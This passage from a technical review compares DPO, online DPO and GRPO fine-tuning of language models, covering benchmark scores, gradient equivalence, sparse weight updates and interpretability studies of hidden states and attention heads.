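| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved about half as much as online DPO in mathematics and on AlpacaEval 2. Online DPO and GRPO were nearly equal in mathematics, and each scored higher in one of the two chat comparisons. Online DPO still reached 58.9 on Math500 when the model generating the responses was updated every 100 steps, so responses can come from an earlier policy if it is not too old.

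The chat scores need some caution. The reward model favoured length, so responses became longer during online training. The researchers did correct for length when choosing which version of each model to test. Online DPO on user requests also lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, so a large gain on chat benchmarks does not mean the model improved overall.

### Why online DPO and GRPO behave alike

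The gradients suggest why the two methods gave such similar results. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and compares each reward with the group's average. If a group contains one correct response with a reward of 1 and one incorrect response with a reward of 0, the average is 0.5. Lanchantin and colleagues use a version without length normalization, which then changes the weights in the direction

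$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

up to a constant factor and leaving out the KL penalty. The DPO gradient on the same pair has exactly the same bracket, multiplied by $\beta\sigma(-m)$ instead of one half. Both methods raise the correct response and lower the incorrect one through the same layers. They differ in how hard they push, because DPO's factor shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, while GRPO keeps pushing for as long as the policy produces both kinds of response.

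GRPO usually trains on every response in a larger group, whereas DPO trains on one pair. In mathematics, the results did not change substantially when Lanchantin and colleagues applied DPO to every combination of a correct and an incorrect response, or when they added the GRPO loss to this version of DPO.

The source of the responses may matter more for DPO's side effects. During online and semi-online training in mathematics, the probability of preferred responses did not fall substantially, and adding an SFT term did not help, so the loss does not inevitably cause likelihood displacement. However, the model's next-token predictions became much more concentrated under both online DPO and GRPO. No such change was detected with offline DPO, but it was measured on responses from the starting model, so the test could have missed it.

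### How developers combine the methods

Developers often use DPO and reinforcement learning one after the other. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tulu 3 models with SFT, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Its OLMo 2 models also went through DPO after SFT. DeepSeek instead trained R1-Zero with GRPO directly after pretraining, as Mukherjee and colleagues note. The open recipe *Rufus-Air* uses reinforcement learning with a reward model.

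Running DPO before reinforcement learning also complicates comparisons, because the model already has some of the behaviour that reinforcement learning would otherwise produce.

### Weight changes under both methods

Reinforcement learning and DPO both leave most stored weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 80.8% of weights stayed the same in a model trained with PPO, and 68.5% and 86.0% in two trained with GRPO, compared with 81.4% and 95.2% in the Tulu models after DPO. The GRPO update they analysed spanned 99.4% of the available directions, almost the same as for DPO. Rounding inflates the share of unchanged weights in all of these models, so the similarity partly reflects their shared low learning rates and number format.

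The weights that change also overlap across methods. Mukherjee and colleagues compared a DPO model with one trained by PRIME, an online algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps. Both runs started from the same SFT model but used different data. Of the weights that DPO changed, 59.1% also changed under PRIME, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. As with repeated DPO runs, rounding could account for part of the overlap.

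The KL penalty does not explain the small changes either. GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. This also weakens Lee and colleagues' explanation for DPO's small, scattered changes, although the test used GRPO rather than DPO.

There is a similar one-direction claim about reinforcement learning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the gains in reasoning come mainly from the strongest direction of the weight update, and that this direction develops in a nearly straight line during training. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) calls this finding well supported for training with automatically checked answers. As with DPO, the update can have a few strong directions and still be nearly full rank.

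This finding concerns weights, whereas Raina and colleagues measured shifts in hidden states after DPO, so it does not show that reinforcement learning shifts the hidden states for every prompt in the same way. Nobody appears to have repeated their measurements on PPO or GRPO models trained from the same starting point and on the same prompts.

### Hidden states and internal features

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked whether training changes a model's internals more than random variation between training runs does. They used SFT, DPO and GRPO to train separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions. For each trained model, they linked sparse-autoencoder features in layer 14 to the layer 22 features that tended to be active with them, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is the share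 of their combined links that appear in only one of them.

| Training | Distance from the starting model | Distance between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

SFT clearly changed the links. After DPO, the model was barely farther from its starting point than two DPO runs were from each other, and for GRPO the ranges of these two distances overlapped almost completely. But GRPO improved the model's accuracy on the task, so GRPO, like DPO, can visibly change behaviour with little detectable internal change.

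However, the training was light, and the researchers measured the links on general text, where changes specific to function calls might not show. They also trained all the weights with GRPO but used LoRA on the attention matrices for SFT and DPO. They stress that failing to detect a change does not prove there was none.

Other studies have found differences between the methods. DPO made preferred and dispreferred responses harder for a linear probe to separate in two of the three models that Sinha and colleagues trained, whereas GRPO made them easier to separate and PPO made little difference. The two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, therefore differed from each other as well as from DPO. The six methods in the study also used different versions of the dataset.

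*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which PPO and GRPO made internal activity stronger and less concentrated, while DPO had weaker or inconsistent effects. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reproduced the reinforcement learning results on two of that study's three measures. All four trained models showed stronger activity and a flatter distribution of strengths on all three kinds of task. The result on the third measure did not reproduce, and in one case the measure fell by more than 90% even though the model had improved. Stronger activity may be a real effect of reinforcement learning, but it is unclear whether it comes from the loss or from training on newly sampled responses, which offline DPO does not use.

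*Circuit Condensation* (2026) suggests otherwise. On short-answer tasks, both DPO and GRPO concentrated the model's behaviour in fewer components. The effective number fell to 51% of its original value after DPO and 72% after GRPO. But DPO also made the model much worse at predicting general text, with perplexity nearly 13 times higher, while GRPO caused no such damage. As the paper notes, these runs are not a matched comparison, and the damage suggests that the DPO models had moved much further from their starting point.

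### Whether the methods use the same machinery

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, SFT and DPO. They then measured how often the models' answers followed a supplied text that contradicted what the models had memorized. Over four runs, DPO raised this rate by 9.2 percentage points, while the main version of GRPO raised it by 0.6. The DPO pairs directly rewarded following the text, whereas most of the GRPO versions rewarded correct answers to ordinary questions, so the gap reflects what the training rewarded at least as much as the algorithm.

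Switching off each of the model's 336 attention heads in turn showed which ones mattered most. Seven of the eight most important heads were the same before and after DPO, and all eight were the same before and after GRPO. None of them were among the most important heads for a different task, recalling facts from memory. The overlap is more informative for DPO, which changed the behaviour considerably, than for GRPO, which hardly changed it and so would not be expected to change the heads behind it.

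They also computed a direction that separated cases where the starting model followed the text from cases where it relied on memory. Recomputing it in the trained model as DPO progressed gave nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.968 to the original. Subtracting the original direction removed most of DPO's gain, while adding it to the starting model recovered 35% of the gain at a strength that caused no notable side effects. These results support the view that DPO strengthens something the model already had, but they also suggest that a single fixed vector cannot fully replace the training.

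The evidence about embeddings is less direct. Wu, Li and colleagues found few changes to either embedding table after reinforcement learning with checked answers, and a low learning rate limits how far a weight can move under PPO and GRPO, as it does under DPO. But Chen and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues used LoRA for DPO, which kept the tables fixed, so their comparisons cannot show whether the methods would change the tables differently.

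Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model can change behaviour a great deal while changing the stored weights little. On present evidence, this is mostly due to post-training at low learning rates rather than to DPO in particular. It is not yet known whether the two methods also shift the hidden states in the same way. Lanchantin and colleagues' models would suit a direct test, because their online DPO and GRPO versions share a starting model, prompts and reward signal, and reach similar scores. Comparing their embedding tables and hidden-state shifts would come closer to isolating the effect of the loss than any comparison so far.
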